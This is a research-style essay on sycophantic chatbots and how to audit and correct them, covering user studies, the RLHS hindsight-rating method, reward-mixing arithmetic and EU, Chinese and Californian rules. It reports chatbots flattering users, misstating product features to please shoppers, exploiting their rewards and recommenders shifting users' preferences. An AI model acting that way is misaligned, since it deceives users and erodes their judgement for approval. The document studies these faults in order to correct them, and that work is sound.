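Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found a harm that users didn't seem to notice. They first tested 11 chatbot models, which approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of that person's actions. In the third, 800 participants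 talked to an approving or disapproving chatbot about a real conflict from their own past.

The figures below compare people who got approval with people who got disapproval.

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with the reply's tone varied | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply's stated source varied | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% |

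In the live chat, these changes were about one point and half a point, respectively, on a seven-point scale. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault in them, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

People nevertheless rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the live chat, they also trusted the approving chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Ratings, trust and intended return all depend on how much people liked the reply, so a company that tracked them would see higher scores on all three for the version that made people less ready to apologise.

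It is less clear how much harm the approval did. In the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdict gives some reason to think an apology was due. In the live chat, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to stop blaming themselves. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Without one, the results can't show how much of the gap came from approval making people stubborn and how much from disapproval making them contrite. The researchers also measured what people intended to do, not whether anyone apologised.

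The experiments show that the approving chatbot has a downside, but not that users would reject the chatbot if they knew about that downside. Participants often called it "objective", "fair" or "honest", so many probably didn't realise it was biased towards approving of them. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments on political topics in which people likewise saw flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as biased. Approval based on a mistake about what the system is doing isn't endorsement, though some people might still approve after learning the truth.

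Some people choose flattery even after trying alternatives. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one, then chose which to continue with. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The experiment doesn't show what they would choose if they knew the chatbot was designed to flatter them, and they couldn't learn from a short chat how months of flattery would affect them.

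Users who have noticed the flattery can give a more informed verdict on it, and they disagree. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what people wrote about ChatGPT's tendency to agree with them. Some complained that its feedback meant nothing if it would validate any position, or that it encouraged people to cut themselves off from friends. Others valued it as emotional support. The complaints show that some users reject the flattery, but people who post about a problem may not be typical users, so we can't tell from these comments how common either view is.

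People also don't always prefer the reply that agrees with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three large collections of people's choices between chatbot replies and found that the preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. An auditor who finds that a new version agrees more still has to check whether the extra agreement was deserved, as in the tests that separate people who were at fault from people who weren't.

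### What people report weeks later

In the experiments with flattering chatbots, people gave their opinions soon after the conversation. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers waited two to three weeks before asking for them. The trial, led by the UK AI Security Institute, had 2,302 British participants. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen comparison group talked to it about hobbies.

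At the follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Even for very severe problems, the figure was 62%. But their wellbeing was slightly worse than the hobby group's right after the conversation, and by the follow-up the difference was close to zero (−0.02 on a standardised score, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.04).

People who followed the personal advice reported larger gains in wellbeing than people who didn't, but the same was true in the comparison group, where the advice was about hobbies. Without that group, a company could have presented the larger gains as proof that the personal advice worked. About 6% to 8% of participants got worse by a clinically meaningful amount on short tests for depression or anxiety. The share was about the same in every group, so it gives no sign that personal advice caused the decline.

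The trial is stronger evidence of a missing benefit than of harm, and it doesn't show whether participants rejected what they had liked. People may want career advice to help their careers, and a wellbeing questionnaire wouldn't measure that benefit. Each participant had only one conversation, and a filter removed harmful replies. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none.

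*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) randomly assigned people to make a decision without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one, or after talking to a more flattering one. The two chatbots had the same instructions, except that the flattering one was also told to help people feel confident in the choice they were leaning toward. By comparing the three groups, researchers can separate the effect of flattery from the effect of talking the decision over with any chatbot.

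### Highly rated conversations that some users regretted

Experiments can't easily include the most troubling conversations, so researchers have to look for them in real use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study led from Anthropic, used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude. They looked for conversations that could disempower a user in one of three ways:

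- The user could come to believe something false, such as a story of persecution that the chatbot confirms.
- The user could hand over a moral judgement, such as whether a partner is "toxic".
- The user could hand over a personal decision or action, such as what to write to someone they love, and send the chatbot's words unchanged.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Training on those ratings would reinforce the conversations that most worried the researchers.

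The researchers suggest that the ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, which would be a preference rather than a mistake. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, and users may praise a highly emotional conversation for reasons unrelated to the risk. The study mostly measured the *potential* for harm, since a transcript seldom shows what someone did next.

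Some users sent messages that Claude had written and later came back to say that they regretted it. One comment was "it wasn't me", and another was "I should have listened to my own intuition". These users had asked for the help and used it, then rejected it after seeing the results. These are the clearest rejections in any of these studies, because the users volunteered them without being asked by a researcher. They show that people can later reject a conversation they wanted at the time, but as individual cases they don't show how often this happens.

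### How an average hides harm

When harm is concentrated in a small group, an overall figure may barely move. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are unusually susceptible to flattery, and a new version raises their rate of bad outcomes, such as a broken friendship, from 1% to 41%. Everyone else's rate stays at 1%. Among 10,000 users, the numbers are:

| Group | Users | Bad outcomes before | Bad outcomes after |
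|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | 200 | 2 | 82 |
| Everyone else | 9,800 | 98 | 98 |
| All users | 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 180 (1.8%) |

The susceptible users are now 41 times as likely to be harmed, but the overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.8%. A small benefit to everyone else could offset even that increase. If the new version also cut the other users' bad outcomes from 98 to 17, the total would fall from 100 to 99, and the company could truthfully report an improvement.

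An ordinary trial with 1,000 users on each version would probably miss the rise to 1.8%, because it would have only about a one in three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The company would need roughly 3,400 users on each version to raise that chance to 80%. But about 20 of the 1,000 users on each version would be susceptible. Around 8 of those on the new version would have bad outcomes, compared with 0 or 1 on the old one, and that difference is large enough to detect even in groups of 20.

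This works only if the company names the groups before the trial, based on earlier evidence. If it searches 50 groups afterward, it should expect two or three to show a "significant" difference by chance alone. For a chatbot, the groups might include people who mention distress, people who ask for reassurance and people who use it late at night. As another safeguard, Luettgau and colleagues counted how many individuals got clearly worse as well as comparing averages. This can detect harm in a group nobody thought to name, but it needs the larger sample.

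### Running the audit

Suppose a company has trained a new version of its relationship-advice chatbot to earn more thumbs-up ratings, and wants to know whether users endorse the result. None of the studies above is enough for this audit on its own, but the company could combine their methods.

1. **Fix the outcomes before anyone uses the new version.** The company writes down one main outcome, when it will measure it, which groups it will report separately and what result will count as failure. Anderson and colleagues suggest regret, clarity about one's situation and progress towards one's goals. The company keeps this outcome out of training and out of the choice between versions.
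2. **Keep a comparison group off the new version.** The company randomly assigns some users to the old version until the audit ends. Comparing people who chose the new version with people who didn't would be much weaker, since the two groups may differ in other ways.
3. **Ask twice.** Users rate the conversation when it ends, and again after enough time for something to have come of it. A day may be enough for a late-night game, but advice about a relationship needs a month or more. The company should also contact people who have stopped using the chatbot, because a survey inside the app would leave them out.
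4. **Explain what the system did, then ask again.** Saying that a machine wrote the reply isn't enough. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people trusted a reply less when they thought it came from AI, but it swayed them just as much. A better explanation would say what the company trained the chatbot to increase, and show the reply that the old version would have given to the same message.
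5. **Give the comparison group the same explanation.** These users can say whether they would want the new version, although it hasn't had a chance to change their tastes. If they would refuse it and its current users defend it, the new version may have changed what people want, or its users may have found a benefit that outsiders can't see. The company would have to investigate further.
6. **Report every group, including the people who didn't answer.** The report should give the number who replied in each group and on each version, and include the outcomes that showed no difference.

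The company should then compare the two versions at each stage. Suppose users rate the new version 4.4 out of 5 at the end of a conversation, and the old one 4.0. A month later, after the explanation, the ratings are 3.5 and 3.7. The new version's lead of 0.4 points has become a deficit of 0.2, which is a warning sign. The fall in both ratings may mean only that people are less generous on reflection. Without the comparison group, the company would know that the new version's rating had dropped by 0.9 points, but it wouldn't know that the old version's would have dropped by 0.3 anyway.

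If the new version still led after a month, the company would have good evidence that its users' pleasure in the chatbot was genuine. An audit has to allow for that result, because otherwise it can only confirm a suspicion.

### Weaknesses of the yardstick

Delayed judgements have their own errors, including hindsight bias. If a man follows a chatbot's advice to talk to his brother and the talk goes badly, he may regret asking the chatbot, even though the advice was the best available. Randomly assigning users to the two versions helps, because bad luck should then be about equally common with both. The difference in regret between large groups is therefore more trustworthy than any one person's regret.

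People also give answers that make them look good. Someone may say she wanted to be challenged because it sounds more mature than wanting comfort. Luettgau and colleagues warn that some participants may have reported following the advice and feeling better because they thought the study expected it. One remedy is to replace the question with a real choice by letting users pick, after the explanation, which version they will have from then on. If people praise candour in a survey but keep the flattering version, their choice has consequences for them, but it isn't necessarily more accurate than their survey answer, since people can also choose in a weak moment.

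The wording of the explanation can also push people towards an answer. "We trained this chatbot to please you" and "we trained this chatbot on what users found helpful" could describe the same system. An auditor can test for this by giving each wording to half the users. If the answers depend on the wording, most users probably don't have a settled view.

Low response is a more basic problem. About 95% of the participants in Luettgau and colleagues' trial completed the follow-up, but they had signed up for a study, and ordinary users of an app have much less reason to reply. Suppose that, among the 10,000 users in the earlier example, 40% of those who are fine answer the survey but only 10% of those with bad outcomes do. The company would receive 3,928 good reports and 18 bad ones, and would estimate the rate of bad outcomes at about 0.5% when it is really 1.8%. A comparison group doesn't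 fully correct this, because more bad outcomes go unreported in the version that harms more people.

The hardest weakness to remove is that somebody has to choose which outcome counts as good. Cheng and colleagues treat willingness to make amends as good, and for many quarrels it is. But if a woman is thinking of leaving a partner who bullies her, a chatbot that made her readier to apologise would do harm. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) raises a similar difficulty. Chatbots that opposed people's opinions changed the minds of 59% of them, compared with 33% for chatbots that reinforced their opinions and 31% for balanced ones. A researcher who values open-mindedness might see this as a success, while one who worries about manipulation might see it as a warning.

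Sharma and colleagues try to avoid imposing their own values by asking whether a person's judgements and actions fit that person's values. This test is close to asking what the person endorses, so the philosophical case for giving reflective preferences priority applies to it too. But they had to infer people's values from transcripts, so their own views could still affect which conversations they saw as a loss of control.

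An auditor can reduce this influence by asking users at the start what they hope the conversation will lead to, then asking a month later whether it happened. One user may want to save a friendship, and another may want the courage to end one. Each would judge the chatbot by their own aim, so the auditor would not need to decide who ought to apologise. But some users start without a clear aim, and others change theirs for good reasons. When that happens, the auditor would need to record both the old and new aims and ask why they changed.

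## Correcting the reward, the training and the product

When an audit shows that users reject what a system did, the builder has to work out why before choosing a remedy. A chatbot that learned from ratings given too early needs a different signal. If the signal is reliable up to a point, training the system less strongly on it may be enough. Neither change will satisfy players who object to a game adapting in secret, so the game itself has to change. Fixing the wrong fault can also hide the problem, as when extra safety examples improved a chatbot's test scores but did little to reduce its harmful advice.

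### Rating advice after its outcome

Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot for a television with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture. The shopper will be pleased to hear that two models have it, and if neither does, will find out only after paying. A rating at the end of the conversation therefore rewards the false answer. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, ask for the rating after the outcome instead. The title stands for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", because a language model simulates both the shopper and what happens next:

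1. A simulated shopper with one requirement talks to the chatbot. The chatbot can see the prices and features of three products, and the shopper can't.
2. The shopper buys one of the products or none.
3. A *world model*, a program that predicts the consequences of an action, reveals whether the purchase meets the requirement.
4. The shopper compares two such experiences and picks the better one. The chatbot trains on these choices.

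Liang and colleagues compared this with the same training without step 3. They scored the result as 0 if the shopper bought nothing and −1 if the product failed the requirement. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scores 0.8. When the shoppers rated immediately, their satisfaction rose throughout training while this score fell below zero. When they rated with hindsight, both their satisfaction and the score rose.

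The researchers then had 200 people use the two chatbots, rate them, learn whether their purchase met the requirement, and rate them again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning it (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

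A company that looked only at the first row would have had no reason to change anything. Training on shopping also had a small effect on a separate test of sycophancy, where lower is better. Hindsight training lowered the original model's score from 68.5% to 66.7%, while training on immediate ratings raised it to 70%.

This is unusually good evidence for a remedy because real people judged the result. But the researchers gave participants their requirements, limited them to a few standard questions and prepared the chatbot's answers in advance. The outcome was also easy to check, since a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. Training a chatbot that discusses family quarrels would be harder, because the world model would have to predict how a sister will take an apology.

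Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate world model helps, because builders can keep the conversation out of its input, which stops the chatbot's wording from making the predictions more optimistic. They are right about the wording, but the chatbot still influences what the user does. If the world model wrongly predicts that confrontations go well, training will favour advice to confront people. Hindsight also won't help if the system has changed the person judging, as the assistant did with Alice.

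### Combining an early rating with a later one

A company with real users can wait for real outcomes, but immediate ratings are far more plentiful. It could combine the two in one reward:

R = (1 − w) × I + w × D

I is the immediate rating, D is the delayed rating, and w is the weight on D. All three lie between 0 and 1.

In this invented example, users give a flattering reply an average immediate rating of 0.9, and 40% of them are glad of it a month later, so D is 0.4. A candid reply has an average immediate rating of 0.6 and a D of 0.8. If w, the weight on D, is 0.5 and the immediate rating has the remaining weight, the reward is 0.65 for the flattering reply and 0.70 for the candid one. The candid reply gets the higher reward whenever w is above about 0.43.

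Now suppose only 10% of users answer the later survey, and the company uses the immediate rating alone for everyone else. If p is the share who answer, the average reward becomes:

R = (1 − pw) × I + pw × D

The delayed rating now has an effective weight of 0.05 instead of 0.5, so flattery easily gets the higher reward. If fewer than 43% of users answer, flattery gets the higher reward even when w is 1.

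The company could instead average the delayed ratings of the users who answer and ignore everyone else. This works if those who answer are typical. But if 15% of glad users answer and only 5% of regretful ones do, 67% of the answers about flattery will be positive, compared with 92% of the answers about candour. Flattery then wins narrowly, and sending out more surveys won't correct that.

| Later survey | Reward for flattery | Reward for candour |
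|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 10% answer, and immediate ratings fill the gaps | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Only the answers count, and glad users answer more often | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| The same answers, weighted by response rate | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The last row weights each glad answer by 1/0.15 and each regretful one by 1/0.05, which restores the true averages. To set these weights, the company has to know how often each kind of user answers. It could estimate this by paying a random sample of people who ignored the survey to reply, though some still won't.

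A company can also predict the outcomes it doesn't observe. Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of long-term signal, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty or see another person's view. The second uses a model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. The third compares whole conversations by what followed from them.

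The predictions can speed up learning through *potential-based shaping*, which adds the change in the predicted outcome to each turn's reward. Over a whole conversation, these amounts cancel out except for the starting prediction, which the chatbot can't influence. So a wrong prediction may slow learning, but it doesn't change which behaviour earns the most reward. This holds only if the real outcome still supplies the final reward. If the company substitutes the prediction for every missing answer, the prediction becomes the reward, and the chatbot can learn to exploit its errors.

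Recommendation systems can combine surveys with behaviour in a similar way. *Recommendation and Temptation* proposes using people's explicit ratings alongside their choices to separate what enriches them from what merely tempts them. But surveys also have biases. In the Twitter audit, lists built from people's stated wishes still contained many attacks on the other political side.

### Separating impulsive visits from considered ones

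Some evidence of value needs no survey. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, a study from Meta, infer what users value from the timing of their return visits. They assume that a moreish session makes someone likely to come back very soon, while a useful session has a weaker but longer-lasting pull. Each session raises the rate of later visits by:

α₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂t)

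Here t is the time since the session. The number of extra visits it prompts is α₁ through impulse and α₂ through usefulness, and β₁ and β₂ set how fast each effect fades. Their simulations mostly used β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1. If the unit of time is a day, two invented sessions would have these effects:

| Time since the session | Moreish session (α₁ = 0.4, α₂ = 0.1) | Useful session (α₁ = 0.1, α₂ = 0.4) |
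|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1.70 visits a day | 0.80 visits a day |
| One day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Two days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Each session prompts half an extra visit on average, so the timing of visits can distinguish impulse from usefulness, but the number of visits can't. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a recommender with enough data can learn both effects for each user. It can then rank items by usefulness alone. In their simulations, this ranking gave users the most value available, while ranking by engagement gave them about half as much when impulse and usefulness conflicted even slightly.

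The simulated users behaved exactly as the model assumes, so these results test the calculation but not the psychological assumptions behind it. When both effects fade at the same speed, the method can't separate them. It also leaves out long-term addiction, in which people return regardless of how their last visit went. The proof assumes that what the platform shows doesn't depend on when the person visited before, which is rarely true of a personalised feed. The method also needs a lot of data: one experiment used about a million sessions from a single simulated user. One proposed solution is to pool data from people who behave alike. For now, the timing of returns is more useful as a check on other signals than as a reward.

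### Stopping before the reward misleads

If a reward ranks ordinary replies well and fails only on extreme ones, the builder may be able to keep it and train less, for example by using a stronger KL penalty. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty reduces reward hacking, but object that it also blocks improvements because it restricts every word choice.

An alternative is to look for unusual replies. Researchers trained a reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict people's preferences, then compared replies using the information that remained. Across four language models and 15 datasets, replies that exploited the reward were far from those the model gave before reinforcement learning. Builders can penalise that distance during training, or track the share of replies that are outliers and stop training when it rises. At the suggested threshold, about 1% of ordinary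 replies would count as outliers by chance.

Stopping training early gives up any real improvement still to come. An outlier test can also miss a fault that was already common. In the sisters' quarrel example, the original model already flattered occasionally, so the extra flattery after training may not look unusual. A penalty on agreement, like the one Shapira and colleagues derived, would address this fault more directly if the builder had a reliable detector. Without one, the builder needs informed judgements from outside the reward to know when to stop.

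### Caps and alarms

A cap is a simpler limit, a level beyond which more positive feeling earns nothing. In the same example, curt, candid and flattering replies earn 0, 0.8 and 1. This is what happens under the hardest training (b = 0.05):

| Cap on the reward | Flattering replies | Mean endorsed value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | −0.29 |
| 0.9 | 45% | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 0.85 |

With the cap at 0.8, flattery earns no more than candour, so training removes the curt replies and keeps the other two in their original ratio of nine to one. The cap removes the incentive to flatter without reducing the flattery that was already there. Candid replies will please people more in some conversations than in others, so a single cap will sometimes be too high to help. Where it is too low, the chatbot gains nothing by improving a barely adequate reply.

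The closest test of a cap is the yes-or-no reward used for the AI companion Echo-N1. Zhang and colleagues chose reference replies that scored only three out of five, and beating one by a wide margin earned no more than beating it narrowly. Turning the continuous score into a yes or no only delayed the exploitation of the reward, so a builder shouldn't rely on a cap alone.

A stricter limit is to keep inferred emotion out of the reward and use it only as an alarm for distress. The reward comes from something else, such as whether the system's information is correct, and an alarm prompts the system to slow down or offer help. Because the system isn't rewarded when users look calm, training doesn't push it to make people hide their distress or to remove difficulty they enjoy.

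The weakness is false alarms. If 1% of conversations involve serious distress, a detector with the same error rates as the one in the frustration example would be right in only about 4% of its alarms. That is enough to justify asking how someone is, but not contacting their family. For half its alarms to be correct, the detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 20% to about 0.8%.

Patterns over time may work better than single estimates. Anderson and colleagues suggest watching for repeated requests for reassurance, growing certainty on weak evidence, or signs that someone is losing sleep. The chatbot could then slow the conversation, name the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different kind of help, before it suggests outside support. Nobody has yet shown that this works. It could also fail if managers choose whichever version of the chatbot raises the fewest alarms, because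 the alarms would then be part of the reward.

Limits on use can also be designed to maintain engagement. *Learning to Take a Break* (Saig and Rosenfeld) proposes learning when to prompt each user to pause, because reminders that people set up themselves may come at the wrong times. The system aims at long-term engagement, so it would suggest a break to someone who is about to burn out and quit, but its objective gives no reason to suggest one to someone who would scroll all night for years without tiring of it.

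### Penalising changes in what people want

None of these limits would stop a system from gradually making people easier to please. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to detect this before a company releases a new recommender, and then to train against it. The method has three steps:

1. Train a model on records of what past users saw and chose, so that it predicts how their preferences change.
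2. Use the model to simulate what a new recommender would do to the same users.
3. Compare the predicted preferences with two baselines. One is what each user wanted at the start. The other is what they would have come to want if the system had shown them random items, which the researchers call the "natural" shift.

The penalised recommender then maximises the sum of three scores for the items people choose, one from the user's current preferences and one from each of the two baselines. Bob, who came to believe in conspiracy theories, would now give items about these theories a high score, but his original preferences would count heavily against them.

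Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users who each made ten choices. The users acted more predictably once their preferences had moved to a certain region, so a recommender could gain engagement by shifting their preferences there.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | "Natural" preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
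| Plans ahead | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| Looks one step ahead, with the penalty | 6.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| Plans ahead, with the penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement by recommending items that had slightly negative value under users' original preferences. The penalty reduced that engagement by about 30% and made the recommender's choices acceptable by all three standards. Part of the improvement in the sum is expected, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise it.

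In those results, the penalised recommender had direct access to how users' preferences changed. A real company doesn't have that access, so the researchers also trained a penalised recommender using only their learned model of users. It did nearly as well, with a sum of 15.5. But the learned model overestimated the sum for the unpenalised recommender that planned ahead, at 8.9 instead of 6.3. The model still ranked the recommenders correctly, but a less accurate one might make the most manipulative system look safe.

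The method also needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and random recommendations are a crude guide to how someone would have developed otherwise. Its largest drawback is that it would discourage welcome changes. If a recommender introduces a beginner to difficult music and the beginner comes to love it, neither baseline includes that change, so the recommender would be penalized. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of caution.

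### Letting users see and set the adaptation

The woman who beat the monster on her fortieth attempt wanted to switch difficulty adjustment off, though she didn't object to it in principle. A game can allow this with a menu that shows what the game adjusts and when, and a chatbot can show users what it has inferred about their mood and let them correct it. For recommendations, *CTRL-Rec* (2025) takes requests in plain language, which is easier than finding the right setting but still requires users to know what to ask for.

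The studies of a memory game and an educational game in which some players set their own difficulty provide modest evidence that people like this control. They compared choosing the difficulty with not choosing it, and didn't test whether players approve of an adaptive system once they can inspect it.

Being open with players can reduce their engagement. If hidden help in *Flappy Bird* worked because players mistook it for their own skill, telling them about it would spoil the effect, and some players would rather not know. A designer could ask them once, before the game starts, whether they want help and whether they want to be told each time they get it. The more likely failure is that most people never open the menu and so play with the default setting.

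### Roles and an opt-in wellbeing mode

Anderson and colleagues want every major provider of language models to offer at least one mode that it trains and tests for long-term wellbeing. Users would choose a role for the chatbot. A *concierge* does what they ask, a *collaborator* thinks a problem through with them, and a *coach* challenges them. When the chatbot disagrees, it would briefly explain why in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it or change the role.

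A role chosen at the start of a conversation may stop fitting. Someone brainstorming a business idea at midnight may want a collaborator, then mention not having slept for three days. Anderson and colleagues argue that current systems rarely switch from enthusiasm to caution. They also want companies to disclose what each mode optimises and to repeat the same wellbeing tests after every major update. These proposals go further than the changes OpenAI promised after its 2025 update, which concerned how it tests and approves releases.

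An easier option is to leave the training alone and add menus, reminders and instructions to the product. Anderson and colleagues argue that a model trained for approval will continue to counteract these additions. The experiments with validation-seeking users support them, since asking the trained chatbots to be honest hardly helped.

Anderson and colleagues take the charge of paternalism seriously. They point out that good advisers say unwelcome things, and give the examples of a parent who refuses a child sweets and a mentor who doesn't praise every idea. For a company's relationship with adults, the parent is a poor model and the mentor a better one, because people choose their mentors and can leave them. An opt-in mode is justified for the same reason, as long as leaving it is as easy as joining.

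An optional wellbeing mode protects only the people who choose it, and nobody knows how many would. Nearly half of the people offered a choice of flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots did not choose the flattering one, so there is some demand for the alternatives. But the people who depend most on reassurance may be the least likely to give it up, and a company that earns more from heavier use has a reason to hide the mode deep in its settings. The default mode therefore needs its own safeguards.

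### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has prohibited emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions since February 2025, according to the European Commission's official summary, *AI Act*. The law firm Freshfields explains that the ban is meant to protect people from intrusion and discrimination where others hold power over them. The ban covers systems that infer feelings such as anger, sadness or happiness.

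According to Agent Scout (2026), which summarises an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, the ban applies to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or voice, but not from text. So a school in the EU can't use a mathematics tutor that reads pupils' frustration from their faces, but this ban doesn't stop a chatbot from estimating users' moods from their messages. The ban also has narrow exceptions for medical purposes.

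Outside work and education, emotion recognition from biometric data is legal but counts as high-risk. This category includes a game that infers players' emotions from their faces at home. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lawmakers have postponed the detailed rules for this category until 2 December 2027.

The Act also prohibits some manipulation, whatever data the system uses. The ban, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It applies only if the resulting decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A companion app that hints at a secret to keep someone talking for another minute would probably not meet that condition, but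 one that isolated someone over months might.

China regulates emotional chatbots more directly. Its interim measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, as Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports. They cover services that imitate human personality in continuous emotional interaction with users. These services may not generate content for minors that could trigger extreme emotional responses or promote harmful habits, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). Providers are liable if they don't comply, as Duball notes in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*.

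Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) explains that users' emotional dependence is one of the risks that prompted the measures. Just Security argues that the United States should also treat dependence as a risk for people of every age, because its state laws are fragmented and focus on children and suicide prevention.

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, which has been in force since January 2026, fits that description. Companies must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. The law does not cover game characters that can talk only about the game.

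The EU and California rules restrict certain uses and tactics and require certain warnings, but neither sets a general rule for what a company may train a chatbot to maximise. A company can comply with both and still reward its chatbot for whatever makes users feel best in the moment.

### Which remedy to try first

| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
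| Users give high ratings and regret the result later | They rate before they know the outcome | Ratings with hindsight | Good for shopping advice, from a study of 200 people; untested for personal advice |
| Hearts or smiles rise, but private reports of mood don't | The system has learned to produce the signal | Remove that signal or reduce its weight | Moderate: Facebook's own data after it stopped counting angry reactions |
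| Sessions get longer while fewer people return | The content is moreish | Check the timing of return visits | Weak for the full method, which has only simulations behind it |
| The reward rises while informed judgements get worse | Training has pushed the reward too far | Stop earlier or strengthen the KL penalty | Moderate for reward hacking in general; weak for caps on emotion scores |
| The same behaviour earns more from the same people each month | The system may be changing what they want | Compare with people who don't use it, then penalise the shift | Weak: simulated users only |
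| The chatbot approves of more people who are at fault | It is serving an average that includes people who want validation | Let users state their goal or choose a role | Mixed: stated goals made it stricter with most users and more indulgent with validation-seekers |
| Most distress alarms are false | Serious distress is rare | Use alarms only to offer help that people can ignore | The arithmetic is sound, but the remedy is untested |
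| Users object when they learn how the system adapts | The adaptation was hidden | Show it and let them switch it off | Modest: a few game studies in which players set the difficulty |
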